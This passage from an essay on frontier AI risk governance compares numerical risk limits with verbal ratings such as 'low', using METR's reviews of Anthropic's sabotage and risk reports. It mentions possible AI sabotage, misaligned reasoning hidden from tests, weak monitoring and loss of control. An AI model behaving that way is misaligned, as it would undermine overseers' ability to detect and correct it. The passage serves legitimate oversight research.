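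The benchmark is also demanding. Nuclear power and aviation developed their practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents, and the graders accept that low scores may be natural for a young industry. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, three times the median. It would have scored only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas graded. The companies could learn a lot from each other about governance, but none had a good method for setting and justifying limits.

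The grades cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3.4 has no numerical limit on likelihood either, so it would probably score no higher on that criterion.

### The case for arguments without a limit

The Frontier Model Forum considers risk limits hard to apply reliably, and it lists how a model's test results translate into risk as an open question. This is also a problem for the indirect method, because a company cannot derive a capability threshold from a risk limit without knowing how much a capability adds to the risk. One advantage of the method is that experts can make this difficult estimate once, before a particular release is at stake.

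The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, since one test rarely shows that a model has crossed a threshold. For biology, these include laboratory tasks, attempts by experts to get dangerous advice from the model, and studies of whether novices do better with its help. The Forum does not know which combination is enough. A single probability would leave out much of this information. For example, two models could both receive an estimate of 1 in 10,000, one based on a large trial in which novices failed and the other based on guesses by three experts.

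Anthropic prefers a strong argument to tests named in advance because AI changes so fast. This is a good objection to fixed capability tests, some of which Anthropic's models have already outgrown, but a weaker one to a limit on risk, which does not specify any test. Koessler and colleagues count it as an advantage of risk limits that companies can change how they estimate and reduce the risk while the limit stays the same.

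A company could also set out its evidence at length and finish with a numerical range, such as 0.1% to 2% per year. Readers who disagreed with a step could then change it and see how much the result moved. Anthropic's August report already has a suitable structure of numbered claims and supporting claims, but the company expresses likelihood in words rather than numbers. In one supporting claim, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from customers' use of a misaligned model is "unlikely compared with internal usage", which ranks the two likelihoods without giving a value for either.

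The best argument for describing likelihood in words instead of numbers is that a number can imply knowledge that nobody has. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to seize control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even for the coming months, because automated research might suddenly produce much more capable systems. An honest range might then run from 0.01% to 20%, and if a limit fell within that range, nobody could tell whether the risk exceeded it. Publishing the range would still be useful, because readers would learn that the risk could be as high as 20%, which few would infer from the word "low".

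### METR's attempts to check "low"

METR has reviewed Anthropic's verbal ratings several times, which shows how much an outsider can verify when there is no number.

| Review | Danger | Anthropic's rating | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low | Agreed that it was "low" |
| May 2026 | Automated research | Very low | Anthropic's report did not adequately support the rating |
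| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Agreed as a best guess, but could not rule out a higher risk |
| November 2026 | Automated research | Low | Agreed, but thought Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Opus 4 was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2025) agreed that the risk was "low". Without the "very", METR could have meant that the risk was ten times higher, or the two estimates could be the same. METR's objection to the report's reasoning is more informative than either rating. METR thought it was possible, though unlikely, that Opus 4 was doing a significant amount of misaligned thinking that Anthropic's tests would not reveal.

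METR's May review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the rating of "very low" rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR could judge this evidence weak without a definition of "very low", because the opinions of 16 people could hardly distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% one. Outsiders can therefore reject a poor argument for a verbal rating even when they cannot show that the rating is wrong.

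The October 2026 review was a harder test. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. After its feedback, the reviewers made only minor changes that did not alter their conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have seen the same risk rating but had a more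 favourable impression of the reasons for it.

This finding matters more for the future than the rating, which is "low" whether the models lack ability or the safeguards work. If the risk is low because the models lack ability, it could rise with the next model even if Anthropic's safeguards stay just as good. A more capable model might be just as safe if the safeguards are what keep the risk low.

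Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose those methods would produce a rating of "low" 90% of the time if the risk was low, and 60% of the time if it was high. Someone who initially thought low and high risk equally likely would then be only 60% confident that the risk was low after reading a "low" rating (0.9 ÷ 1.5). A numerical rating from the same methods would have the same weakness. Evidence about how often the methods fail would help, for example from tests on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned.

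For the November review, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other data. It could also tell readers whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. The threshold for automated research is a doubling of the rate of progress, so METR and Anthropic could see how close their figures were, but they had no figures to compare for "low".

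Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and independent investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that scientists can form their own estimates and judge whether the evaluators are any good. Competitors would benefit too, because they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which rarely have enough detail for them to copy those methods. She does not propose a numerical limit as the immediate remedy.

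A numerical limit would also need that evidence. Records of near misses, failed safeguards and attempted misuse would give estimators data closer to aviation's records of component failures. They would be most useful for harms that people attempt often, such as cyberattacks. For a first engineered pandemic or a first loss of control, they would cover only some of the stages leading to disaster, and experts would still have to guess the likelihood of the rest.
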